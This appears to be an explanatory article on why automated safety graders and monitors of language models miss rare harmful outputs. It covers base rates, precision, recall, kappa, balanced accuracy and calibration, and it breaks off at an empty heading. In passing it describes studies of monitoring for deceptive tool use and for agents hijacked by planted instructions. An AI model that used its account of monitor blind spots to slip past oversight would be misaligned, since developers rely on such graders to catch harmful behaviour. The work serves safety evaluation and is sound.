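# Base rates and missed rare failures in automated safety grading

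## What automated safety graders do and why rare failures are hard to count

Automated safety grading uses one AI system to decide whether the output of another is harmful. Companies that build large language models, and outside researchers who test them, use it to score safety tests, estimate how often a new model will misbehave, and monitor models already in public use. The grader is the system that labels the output, though many papers call it a judge, a monitor or a guard model. A failure is an output that truly belongs to the harmful category being graded. A flag is a grader's verdict, right or wrong, that an output is a failure.

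Most of the difficulty comes from how rarely some kinds of failure occur, which in ordinary use can be only a few times in a hundred thousand replies. Because failures are such a small share of the replies, a grader can agree with careful human reviewers on almost every reply and still miss most of the failures. It can also raise so many false alarms that the real failures are hard to find among them.

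### What a grader reads and what it returns

In the simplest arrangement, a grader reads a piece of text alongside a written safety policy. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) describes the standard version, in which the grader identifies the text's category of harm, if any, and its severity, and the policy determines whether that combination counts as safe or unsafe. The grader can make mistakes at either step. It may overlook a veiled threat, or recognise the threat but misapply the policy. Some graders read only the user's request, while others also read the model's reply.

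A grader needs a longer record to judge agents, which are models that take actions through tools such as email or a file system. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on ordinary office requests that leave room for a harmful mistake. In one task, a manager asks for a meeting with an employee about her poor performance scores. Booking the meeting is fine, but putting the reason on a company-wide calendar is not. A grader that read only the agent's closing message, "the meeting is booked", would find nothing wrong. The BARC-Bench grader therefore receives the request, the whole run of actions, the final reply and files, and the state of the workspace at the end. It also receives a rubric, a written list of the actions that would be harmful in that task. One such action makes the run unsafe, even if the agent completes the task.

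Graders give their verdicts in several forms. Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, returns "safe" or "unsafe". The grader in *SafeHarness* (2026) assigns an agent run one of four levels: no meaningful response; safe behaviour; unsafe intent or a partly executed unsafe action; and a fully executed unsafe action. Petri, an open-source testing toolbox from Anthropic, uses a grader to score each transcript on several scales from 0 to 1, including one for deception. Google's ShieldGemma gives a probability of violation for each of several policies.

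Counting failures requires converting these scores into yes-or-no verdicts. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) treated a ShieldGemma verdict as "unsafe" if any of four policy probabilities exceeded 0.5, and counted a response as unsafe when at least two of three classifiers, including ShieldGemma, flagged it. Both choices affect the count. A higher threshold, for example, flags fewer harmless outputs but misses more failures, so the number of failures a developer reports depends partly on the threshold.

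### Prompted models and trained classifiers

Graders come in two main kinds, which OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) compares. A traditional safety classifier is trained on thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It isn't given the policy behind those labels, so it has to infer the rule from the examples. It is fast and takes little computing power to run, but it must be retrained when the policy changes. A prompted language model is given the policy together with the content and returns a verdict, often with its reasoning. Developers can change its behaviour by rewriting the policy, but each verdict takes more time and computing power.

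The two designs can overlap. The gpt-oss-safeguard models read a policy like any prompted model, but OpenAI also trained them specifically for classification. The more flexible design is not always more accurate. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, but developers don't have that many examples of a failure that hardly ever happens.

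Developers often run the two in sequence. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small classifiers to pick out the relevant content and a slower reasoning model to review it. This saves much computing, but any failure the classifiers miss never reaches the reasoning model.

### Where developers use graders

The most familiar use of automated graders is scoring benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases. For its GPT-5 system card, the safety report that accompanied the model, OpenAI had language models check whether each response broke its policies. Anthropic has included Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a grader misses a failure in these tests, the tested model looks safer than it is.

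Developers also use graders to forecast how often a model will fail after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The team samples real conversations with an existing model, removes the last reply, and has the unreleased model write a new one. Graders label the new replies, and the share they flag becomes the forecast. After release, the team checks the forecast by running the same graders on real traffic. For some kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use, the grader reads the model's written reasoning as well as its reply.

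The last use is monitoring live traffic. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use in which the model calls tools, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Smaller companies also monitor live traffic, including the education company MagicSchool, which runs 21 graders in production (*When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, 2026). Errors here have direct consequences, since a miss leaves a harmful output unnoticed, and a false flag takes up a reviewer's time or, if the grader can block outputs, interrupts a legitimate user.

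People could not do this work unaided. By mid-2025, users were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of usage research. If a reviewer needed ten seconds per message, reading one day's traffic would take some 870,000 people an eight-hour shift. Automated graders also need computing power. In some launches, OpenAI has used as much as 16% of its total computing for safety reasoning.

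Reading a small random sample does not solve the problem, because the sample will usually contain no failures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that graders will mark about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns as harassment. If that were the true rate, a person would have to read more than 11,000 turns, on average, to find one case. It also warns that the automatic labels may be imprecise for behaviour this uncommon. Developers therefore need graders most for rare failures, where a grader's performance is hardest to check.

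### Setting verdicts against the truth

Every graded output falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it is a failure and whether the grader flagged it. Suppose a grader grades 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are failures.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Failure | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not a failure | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The terms that matter for the rest of the subject all come from this table:

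- **Base rate**, or prevalence, is the true share of failures: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- **Apparent rate** is the share that the grader flags: 125 of 1,000, or 12.5%.
- **Recall**, or sensitivity, is the share of true failures that the grader flags: 80 of 100, or 80%. The miss rate is the other 20%.
- **False-positive rate** is the share of non-failures that the grader flags by mistake: 45 of 900, or 5%. Specificity is the other 95%.
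- **Precision** is the share of flags that are true failures: 80 of 125, or 64%. Medicine calls this positive predictive value.

Recall uses only the first row of the table, and the false-positive rate uses only the second. Precision uses both, so it changes with the number of failures in the material even when the grader stays the same.

Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 93.5% here, but a grader that flagged nothing would score 90%. If only one output in 10,000 were a failure, that grader would score 99.99% while missing every failure. We call very low recall on an uncommon category "rare-class blindness" when good overall accuracy or agreement hides it.

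A developer watching live traffic does not have this table and knows only that the grader flagged 125 outputs and left 875 unflagged. Filling in the rest requires reference labels, which are treated as true when checking a grader and usually come from human reviewers. A set of outputs with such labels is a validation sample. Reviewers who read the 125 flagged outputs will find that 80 are real failures, which gives the grader's precision. The 20 missed failures are harder to find because they are among the 875 outputs that nobody had a reason to open. In this example, a reviewer would find one in about every 44 unflagged outputs. If missed failures made up five in every 100,000 unflagged outputs, a reviewer would find one in about every 20,000.

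### Three questions that need separate answers

People who ask whether a grader is "good" may want to know whether it catches failures, whether its flags can be believed, or how common the failure is. Recall is the share of failures the grader catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The grader does not directly measure the base rate, which is the true frequency of the failure. It gives an apparent rate, the share of cases it flags, which includes false flags and omits missed failures.

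A grader's precision and recall can differ widely. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on 1,000 agent runs, 497 of them unsafe. Of the runs Llama Guard 3 flagged, 85.7% were unsafe (its precision), but it caught only 3.8% of the unsafe runs (its recall), or about 19 of the 497. Anyone who checked only its flags would have thought it worked very well. Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model, had a recall of 89.5%, but only because it flagged nearly every run, and fewer than half of its flags were correct.

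Among the stronger models, GPT-5.4 caught 87.1% of the unsafe runs and Gemini 3 Flash only 71.0%, but Gemini 3 Flash gave a more accurate count of failures. The published figures imply that GPT-5.4 flagged about 63% of all runs and Gemini 3 Flash about 44%, when just under 50% were unsafe. Gemini 3 Flash came closer partly because the roughly 92 safe runs it wrongly flagged offset many of the roughly 144 unsafe runs it missed. A grader can therefore produce an accurate total while misjudging many individual runs.

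A grader's false alarms and misses don't reliably cancel out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, showed that the raw share of outputs an imperfect grader flags tends to be too high when the behavior it counts is rare and too low when it is common. The point where overestimates become underestimates depends on the grader's rates of both errors, so two graders can give different counts for the same model.

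Graders can also err by flagging replies that are not failures. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents that keep a memory of earlier tasks, compared a grader's verdicts with human labels and found recall of 0.95 to 1.00 but precision of only 0.50 to 0.69. On the replies that agents wrote with their memory available, the grader raised 112 false flags and missed two failures. The study therefore treated the grader's violation rate as an upper bound.

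The MagicSchool team had the same complaint about its own graders. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* argues that false flags become the main problem once a product is mature, because real failures are by then so rare that even a 1% false-positive rate produces far more false flags than there are real failures. This explains persuasively what overwhelms reviewers, but it is weaker evidence about which error is more serious, since reviewers see every false flag and hardly ever see a miss. The team seems to have recognised the risk of missing real failures, and kept a set of severe ones to check that graders that raised fewer flags still caught them.

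### Why benchmarks hold many failures and ordinary use holds few

Benchmarks contain many failures by design, because a test that every model passes cannot show which model is safer. After its earlier tests became too easy, OpenAI built harder ones around cases that its existing models were handling badly. It cautions that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic. BARC-Bench similarly started from tasks on which one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had acted unsafely in two of three runs. The safest agent tested still committed a violation in at least one of five attempts on 27.3% of the tasks.

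Failure rates on such tests can be very different from those in ordinary use. On OpenAI's challenging prompts, graders marked 21.0% of GPT-5.4's responses as harassment. Williams and colleagues report that graders marked 63.4 of every 100,000 turns as harassment in production. Both are apparent rates, and the first is about 330 times the second. A random sample of 1,000 production turns would contain, on average, less than one flagged case, far too few to compare two models.

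Tests of the graders themselves need failures for a different reason, since estimating recall requires a fair number of them. Li and colleagues built ATBench from paired versions of the same scenario, one in which the agent fails and one in which the danger is absent or the agent handles it properly. The benchmark is therefore split almost evenly between the two, and the team notes that it does not measure how often deployed agents misbehave.

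A test set split evenly between safe and unsafe runs is good for comparing graders, but it makes their precision look higher than it would be where unsafe runs are rare. Gemini 3 Flash's results on ATBench imply that it wrongly flagged about 18% of the safe runs, yet its precision was 79.3% because half the runs were unsafe. The false-positive rate in live use might well be lower, since many of ATBench's safe runs closely resemble unsafe ones and ordinary safe runs are probably easier to recognise. But if the rate stayed near 18% and only a few runs in 100,000 were unsafe, almost every flag would be a false alarm.

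## What probability theory says about grading rare failures

A grader's precision falls as failures become rarer. Bayes' rule gives that precision from the base rate, the recall and the false-positive rate. Suppose three graders each read the same 100,000 conversations, of which 100 are failures. Grader A catches 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations. Grader B catches 20% of the failures and wrongly flags 0.01% of the others. Grader C flags nothing.

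### How the base rate changes precision

Let π be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Failures make up π of the material and the grader flags r of them, so true flags make up πr of everything it reads. Non-failures make up 1 − π and the grader flags f of them, so false flags make up (1 − π)f. Precision is the true flags divided by all the flags:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

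For Grader A this gives 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.00999), or 7.4%. For Grader B it gives 67%. A has four times B's recall, but a flag from B is about nine times as likely to be right.

People have long confused recall with precision. The psychologists Meehl and Rosen (1955) described this problem in psychological testing in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, they noticed that their colleagues treated the chance that a patient with a disorder shows some sign as the chance that a patient with the sign has the disorder. These probabilities can differ greatly. In an example from Petersen's textbook chapter *Prediction*, an HIV test detects 95% of infections, but only 28.5% of the people who test positive are infected, because just 0.3% of the population has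 the virus.

The formula is easier to use with odds. The odds that a flag is right equal the odds of a failure before grading, multiplied by r/f. This ratio, known in medicine as the positive likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the grader is to flag a failure than a non-failure. It is 80 for A and 2,000 for B. At a base rate of 0.1%, the odds of a failure before grading are 1 to 999, so the odds that a flag is right are 80 to 999 for A and about 2 to 1 for B.

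The likelihood ratio belongs to the grader, and the starting odds belong to the material. The same two graders therefore look very different on different material:

| Base rate | Precision of A | Precision of B |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 98.8% | 99.95% |
| 10% | 89.9% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 44.7% | 95.3% |
| 0.1% | 7.4% | 66.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 16.7% |

Suicide prediction covers a similarly wide range of base rates. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a review of published algorithms, found likelihood ratios of about 6 to 10. It calculated that such an algorithm would have a precision of 53% to 66% when predicting repeat self-harm among people just treated for it, but at most 0.1% when predicting suicide in the general population.

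When failures are rare, reducing false flags raises precision much more than catching more failures does. If A caught every failure, its precision would rise only from 7.4% to 9.1%. If it kept its recall of 80% but cut its false-positive rate to 0.1%, its precision would reach 44%. Half of its flags would be right if it cut that rate to about 0.08%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) reached the same conclusion about software that searches computer logs for attacks. Its example is a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even a system that detected every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Changing the recall made much less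 difference. If the system detected only 70% of intrusions, with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 58% of its alarms would still be real.

*Intrusion Detection*, a set of course slides by Beznosov (2012), quotes Axelsson's advice to compare false alarms with the number of intrusions one expects to detect, not with the number of false alarms that could possibly occur. Grader A raises ten false flags for every failure in the material, even though its false-positive rate of 1% sounds low.

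The absence of a flag is also easy to misread. Of the conversations left unflagged, 99.98% are harmless for A and 99.92% for B, but the figure is 99.90% even for C, which never looks for anything. Axelsson called this the base-rate fallacy in reverse. When intrusions are very rare, a system is nearly always right when it raises no alarm, however few intrusions it detects. A developer's report that over 99.9% of unflagged outputs are safe therefore gives readers almost no information about how well the grader works.

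### Three graders count the same failures

The full results for the 100,000 conversations are as follows, with false flags rounded to whole conversations:

| | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True flags | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| False flags | 999 | 10 | 0 |
| Missed failures | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Precision | 7.4% | 67% | undefined |
| Apparent rate | 1.08% | 0.03% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 98.98% | 99.91% | 99.90% |

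The true failure rate is 0.1%. A developer who took the share of flagged conversations as the failure rate would overstate it about elevenfold with A, understate it more than threefold with B, and report a rate of zero with C.

Bayes' rule also gives the size of these errors. The apparent rate divided by the base rate equals recall divided by precision. For A, the apparent rate is 10.8 times the base rate (80% divided by 7.4%), and for B it is 0.3 times the base rate (20% divided by 67%). A grader's apparent rate is therefore right only when its recall and precision are equal, whether both are 90% or both are 30%.

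Lee and colleagues showed that overcounting turns into undercounting above a certain base rate. The same algebra gives that rate as f / (1 − r + f), which is 4.8% for A and about 0.0125% for B. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, A therefore overcounts failures while B undercounts them. A developer who knows both error rates can estimate the true rate from the flags, but can't tell from the flags alone whether the count is too high or too low.

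### Why accuracy and agreement mislead

Accuracy ranks B first, C second and A last. A catches the most failures but ranks below the grader that catches none, because A's 999 false flags outnumber the 80 failures it finds. Vrieze's *Base Rates and Bayes’ Theorem* gives accuracy as recall times the base rate, plus specificity times one minus the base rate. At a base rate of 0.1%, going from no recall to perfect recall therefore adds a tenth of a percentage point to accuracy.

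Meehl and Rosen argued that an efficient psychological test must produce more correct decisions than someone could make from the base rates alone. They complained that published studies hardly ever gave the base rates needed to check this. Grader C is the simplest such baseline, since anyone who knows that failures are rare can say "safe" every time. Grader B barely meets Meehl and Rosen's standard, and grader A doesn't meet it.

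The standard exposes empty claims of high accuracy, but it treats every wrong decision as equally bad, which is rarely true of safety failures. Grader A finds 80 more failures than C and raises 999 more false flags, or about 12.5 for each additional failure found. If a missed failure is a credible plan for violence and a false flag takes a reviewer one minute to check, A is clearly worth having.

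When cases are rare, a model that flags nobody can have higher accuracy than one that catches most of them. *Improving risk prediction for target subpopulations* reports results for a model that used health records to predict suicidal behaviour among multiple sclerosis patients, 52 of whom later showed such behaviour. Flagging nobody would have given an accuracy of 99.3%. At its strictest threshold, the model caught 1 of the 52 and raised 75 false alarms, which gives an accuracy of 98.3% based on the published counts. At a looser threshold, it caught 33 and raised 1,502 false alarms, and accuracy fell to 79.9%.

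Percentage agreement between a grader and human reviewers has the same weakness, because it equals accuracy whenever the reviewers' labels are correct.

Researchers often try to solve this with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. It starts by asking how often two raters would agree if each kept the same number of flags but assigned them at random. Kappa is then the agreement beyond that level, divided by the most that was possible beyond it:

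kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Grader C scores 0, as it should. Grader A agrees with the reference labels on 98.98% of conversations, but chance alone would produce 98.82% agreement because both the grader and the reference call nearly everything safe. A's kappa is therefore only 0.13. B's is 0.31, so kappa ranks B higher even though B misses 80 of the 100 failures.

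Kappa also depends on the base rate, even if a grader's recall and false-positive rate stay the same. On a test set with equal numbers of failures and non-failures, A's kappa would be 0.79 and B's 0.20, which reverses their ranking. Kappa can also be higher for the worse of two graders if their base rates differ. A grader with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate has a kappa of 0.68 on material with a 10% base rate. Grader A has the same recall and a fifth of the false-positive rate, but its kappa is 0.13 because it works on rarer failures. A low kappa therefore doesn't show that a grader is bad, and two kappas are comparable only if the base rates are similar.

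In *Balanced Accuracy*, a position paper written mainly by researchers at Meta, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) object to kappa for another reason. They argue that kappa measures consistency between two raters, whereas someone choosing a grader wants to know how often it is right, and that allowing for chance is irrelevant once the true answers are known. This argument is good when the true answers are known, but weaker for subjects on which careful reviewers disagree, because the reference labels are then opinions too.

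They also criticise the F1 score, an average of precision and recall weighted toward the lower of the two. F1 leaves out correctly unflagged outputs, which they consider a fatal flaw. When failures are rare, leaving these out at least stops thousands of easy cases from inflating the score. But F1 still depends on the base rate, and here it behaves almost exactly like kappa, with A scoring 0.14 and B scoring 0.31.

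### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the plain average of recall and specificity. It contains the same information as Youden's J, a much older statistic from medical testing, which is recall minus the false-positive rate:

J = r − f

balanced accuracy = (J + 1) / 2

Grader A has a J of 0.79 and a balanced accuracy of 0.895. B has 0.20 and 0.60, and C has 0 and 0.50, the same as guessing. Neither measure changes with the base rate, and C ranks last on both.

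The team's main argument is that a higher J gives a stronger and more reliable signal when comparing models. If one model fails more often than another, a grader with fixed error rates will report a difference equal to the true difference multiplied by J. Grader A therefore preserves 79% of any real difference and grader B only 20%. If the number of failures in 100,000 conversations doubles from 100 to 200, A's flags rise by 79 and B's by 20.

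To test this, the team simulated 100,000 cases of choosing one of three graders and using it to rank five models by failure rate. Selecting by balanced accuracy found the best grader 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The advantage over accuracy grew when failures were rarer in the sample used to choose the grader. The simulated models failed between 1% and 50% of the time. Those rates suit difficult benchmarks, but many failures in live traffic are far rarer.

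The argument can break down at lower rates because J measures how much of a difference survives and doesn't account for the random variation around it. When the true count doubles from 100 to 200, A's flags rise by 79, from 1,079 to 1,158. If verdicts are independent, chance alone would typically move the difference between two such counts by about 47, so the rise is only 1.7 times the noise. B's flags rise by 20, from 30 to 50, which is 2.2 times its typical noise of about 9. B therefore gives clearer evidence that the second model is worse, even though its J is a quarter of A's. At failure rates of 1% and 2%, which fall within the simulated range, A gives the clearer evidence.

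Collot and colleagues name several limits of their own, and each matters more as failures become rarer. One is that a grader with higher balanced accuracy may have lower precision, so they advise looking at both error rates as well. Three very different graders share a J of 0.79:

| Recall | False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 79% | 0.01% | 79 | 10 | 89% |
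| 80% | 1% | 80 | 999 | 7.4% |
| 100% | 21% | 100 | 20,979 | 0.5% |

A reviewer could check the first grader's flags in an afternoon but would need weeks to check the last grader's. Balanced accuracy scores the three graders equally because it gives all the failures together the same weight as all the non-failures together. With 999 harmless conversations for every failure, one missed failure counts as much as 999 false flags. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, it would count as much as 9,999. Plain accuracy gives a missed failure and a false flag the same weight at any base rate.

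Neither weighting reflects anyone's judgement of how bad the errors are. Moving from B to A finds 60 more failures and adds about 989 false flags, so A is the better choice if a missed failure is more than about 16.5 times as bad as a false flag. Whether it is that bad depends on the failure and on the cost of review, and can't be determined from any summary score.

The argument for J also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rate on every model it compares. The team acknowledges that this can fail, for instance when a grader favours outputs from itself or a related model. When failures are rare, a tiny difference in the grader's error rates can change the number of flags more than a real difference between the models does. If Grader A wrongly flagged 1.1% of one model's harmless conversations and 1.0% of another's, the difference would add 100 false flags, whereas a real doubling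 of the failure rate would add only 79 flags.

Their remaining concern is that balanced accuracy is unstable when rare categories have few or unreliable labels. They raise this about graders that sort outputs into several categories, but it also applies to yes-or-no graders. A random validation sample of 1,000 conversations would contain, on average, one failure. With exactly one failure in the sample, Grader A's balanced accuracy would be about 0.995 if it caught the failure and 0.495 if it missed it. The base rate doesn't affect balanced accuracy itself, but how reliable an estimate of it is depends heavily on the number of failures in the sample.

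### ROC and precision-recall curves

All the measures so far describe a grader at one threshold. When a grader returns a score, a developer can move the threshold and see how the two kinds of error change. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, whatever the base rate.

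Because an ROC curve doesn't depend on the base rate, it is useful for comparing graders across test sets, but it doesn't show how many flags will be wrong when failures are rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, a grader needs a false-positive rate below about 0.1% for most of its flags to be right. The thresholds that achieve this lie in the leftmost thousandth of an ROC plot. The rest of the area under the curve comes from thresholds at which false flags would outnumber true ones.

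Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured the gap with graders that read records of agents' tool calls. A failure was a run in which the agent followed instructions planted by an attacker, and about half the test runs were failures. One simple classifier had an AUROC of 0.879, and its error rates imply a precision of about 80% on that test set. Its precision would be 7.6% at a base rate of 2%, and 0.4% at a base rate of 0.1%. A neural network that read the sequence of tool calls had an only slightly higher AUROC of 0.936, but its precision at a base rate of 2% would be 23.8%, about three times the simple classifier's.

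A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. Average precision summarises the curve as a single number, roughly the mean precision as recall rises from zero to one. A grader that guesses at random has an average precision of about the base rate of failures, which is 0.5 on an evenly split test set and 0.001 where one output in a thousand is a failure. Average precision is therefore not comparable between test sets with different base rates.

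Researchers also disagree about which curve to prefer. Abbasi and colleagues report AUROC alongside average precision because McDermott and co-authors have questioned the general preference for precision-recall curves when one class is rare. Suppose, for example, that there is one failure among 100,000 conversations. Moving it from second place in the grader's ranking to first raises average precision from 0.5 to 1, while moving it from 1,000th place to 999th raises average precision by about a millionth. AUROC rises by the same tiny amount in both cases. Average precision suits a team that will read only the highest-scoring outputs, but it rises very little when a grader improves on failures it ranks low, and those are the failures behind rare-class blindness.

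Abbasi and colleagues correct for the test set's base rate with a method from earlier work by Siblini and co-authors. At each threshold, they measure recall and the false-positive rate on the test set and use both to calculate precision at a base rate of their choosing. They then average these precisions, weighting each by the recall gained at that threshold. For the simple classifier, the average was 0.52 at a base rate of 10%, 0.23 at 2% and 0.16 at 1%. The method uses every failure in the test set. When they instead discarded failures to reach the desired base rate, the uncertainty interval at 2% was about two and a half times as wide.

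The recalculation is unreliable when the test set is too small to measure the false-positive rate accurately. One classifier in the study raised no false flags on 825 non-failures, but its true false-positive rate could still be roughly 0.4%. With the classifier's recall of 76%, its precision at a base rate of 0.1% could be as low as about 15%, rather than the 100% calculated from zero false flags.

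It also assumes that failures become rarer while everything else stays the same, including the kind of harmless material the grader reads. Abbasi and colleagues found that the kind of harmless material mattered as much as the base rate. When 2% of runs were attacks, the simple classifier's precision was 11.7% if all the other runs were ordinary, and 3.9% if they were all harmless runs built to resemble attacks.

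## What classifier research says about why rare classes are missed

Bayes' rule explains why a grader's flags become less reliable as failures become rarer, but it takes the grader's recall as given. Research shows that recall often falls too, because a classifier trained on material in which one class is rare tends to miss that class. Moving the threshold sometimes solves the problem, but in other cases the developer needs more examples.

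### How training produces misses

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 100,000 conversations, 100 of which are failures. The classifier estimates the probability that each conversation is a failure, and training adjusts it to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the probabilities move away from the true labels. If the classifier starts by giving every conversation 50%, harmless conversations account for 99.9% of the loss, so the quickest way to reduce it is to lower every probability. The probabilities stop falling at about 0.1%, because lowering them further would add more loss on the 100 failures than it would remove on the 99,900 harmless conversations.

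From there, the classifier can improve only by learning what distinguishes failures. Suppose a certain phrase appears in 5 failures and 45 harmless conversations. It is a strong clue, about 111 times as common among failures as among other conversations. But only a tenth of the conversations containing it are failures, so the classifier minimises its loss by giving them a 10% probability of failure. That probability is correct, but a classifier that flags only conversations scoring above 50% will flag none of them. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that standard learning algorithms aim for the highest accuracy, which amounts to using a threshold of 50%.

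van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, simulated the result with logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted evidence and converts the total into a probability. When 1% of cases were events, the median recall at a threshold of 50% was zero. In real data on ovarian tumours, 20% of them malignant, a model caught 31% of the malignant ones at that threshold. Lowering the threshold to 19%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, raised recall to around 70%, while specificity fell from 96% to between 74% and 78%.

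Some learning methods can end up never predicting the rare class. Elkan notes that when all classes but one are rare, C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, often simplifies the tree until it gives every case the same verdict. A grader built this way would flag nothing, like Grader C.

A lower threshold helps only if the classifier has learned to rank failures above other outputs, which is hard to do from a few examples. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) explains part of the difficulty. If a measurement tends to be higher for failures, thousands of harmless outputs show how high it can go without a failure, but five failures probably don't include the lowest value a failure can have. Failures therefore look easier to separate from harmless outputs than they are. The classifier then sets its dividing line too high and classifies the failures below it as safe.

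For a simple model with one explanatory variable, they estimate the resulting bias in the log-odds as roughly

(π − 0.5) / (nπ(1 − π))

where π is the base rate and n the number of observations. When events are rare, this is close to −1 divided by twice the number of events. Five failures would therefore make the estimated odds about 10% too low, and 100 failures would make them only 0.5% too low. The number of failures matters more than their share, as Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, stresses. Twenty events among 1,000 observations are a problem, but 2,000 among 100,000 are not, although the base rate is 2% in both.

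This bias is too small to explain most of the failures to detect rare classes, but the formula covers a model with very few adjustable numbers, while classifiers built from language models have millions. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026) compares two of these classifiers on sorting descriptions of terrorist attacks into nine types. ConfliBERT was first trained on a large body of text about armed conflict. Confli-mBERT was a general-purpose model that Meher trained on the labelled attacks alone. Across three groups of attack types, from most common to rarest, recall fell from 83% to 68% to 53% for ConfliBERT, and from 84% to 62% to 26% for Confli-mBERT. The three rarest types made up 1.7% of the labels, so overall accuracy differed by only four percentage points.

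ConfliBERT's advantage on rare types suggests that a shortage of examples was part of the problem, since background knowledge helped most where examples were fewest. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Meher took ConfliBERT's results from earlier work. Frequency also doesn't explain everything, because some classes are easier to recognise from their wording. Confli-mBERT caught 92% of kidnappings but only 78% of armed assaults, which were about three times as common. It caught 26% of hijackings and 15% of sieges with hostages, even though the sieges were more common in the training data.

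### Choosing a threshold from the costs of errors

The best threshold depends on how bad each error is. Let p be the probability that an output is a failure, c_FP the cost of a false flag and c_FN the cost of a miss. Flagging the output has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP

which rearranges to

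p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, and 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false flag. Elkan generalizes this to cases where correct verdicts can have downsides too, and notes that a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Similarly, a developer may be right to send a reviewer an output that is almost certainly harmless.

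The rule gives every false flag the same weight, but an extra false flag does more harm when reviewers have more flags than they can read, because it may keep them from reaching a real failure. The rule also needs a probability that is correct for the material being graded, and a classifier's score may be correct only for material with the same base rate as its training data.

### How the meaning of a score changes with the base rate

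The odds form of Bayes' rule works for a single score as well as for a flag. The likelihood ratio is then how much more probable that score is among failures than among non-failures, and it stays the same if only the base rate changes. Therefore

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

If a classifier's probabilities are correct on a test set split evenly between failures and non-failures, a score of 0.9 means the odds of failure are 9 to 1. The base-rate odds in that test set are 1 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is 9. At a base rate of 0.1%, the base-rate odds are 1 to 999, so the same score means odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%.

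If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false flag, the developer should still flag this output, because its 0.9% chance of being a failure is well above the threshold of 0.1%. Of every 112 outputs with this score, one would be a failure. Flagging them all would produce 111 false flags, while flagging none would miss one failure, which is as bad as 1,000 false flags.

With a less extreme cost ratio, the answer can change. The table gives the threshold for several ratios, along with the matching score from a classifier that is correct on an evenly split set, when the true base rate is 0.1%:

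| Cost of a miss, in false flags | Flag above this probability | Matching score on the evenly split set |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50% | 0.999 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.990 |
| 100 | 0.99% | 0.909 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.09 |

At a cost ratio of 100, a score of 0.9 falls just short. The fourth row also shows that, at this base rate, leaving such a classifier at its default threshold of 0.5 is right only if a miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a false flag, which is nearly the same weighting that balanced accuracy applies.

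Safety classifiers are often built as if half of all texts were unsafe. LLaDA-Guard, which Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) present in *Safety Reconstructed*, estimates a likelihood ratio by comparing how well a text fits the labels "unsafe" and "safe". The formula that turns this ratio into a probability assumes that the two labels are equally common, and the 40,000 training examples were also half safe and half unsafe. If the likelihood ratios are accurate, an output that LLaDA-Guard rates 90% likely to be unsafe has about a 0.9% chance of being unsafe in traffic where one output in 1,000 is.

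### What an average calibration error can hide

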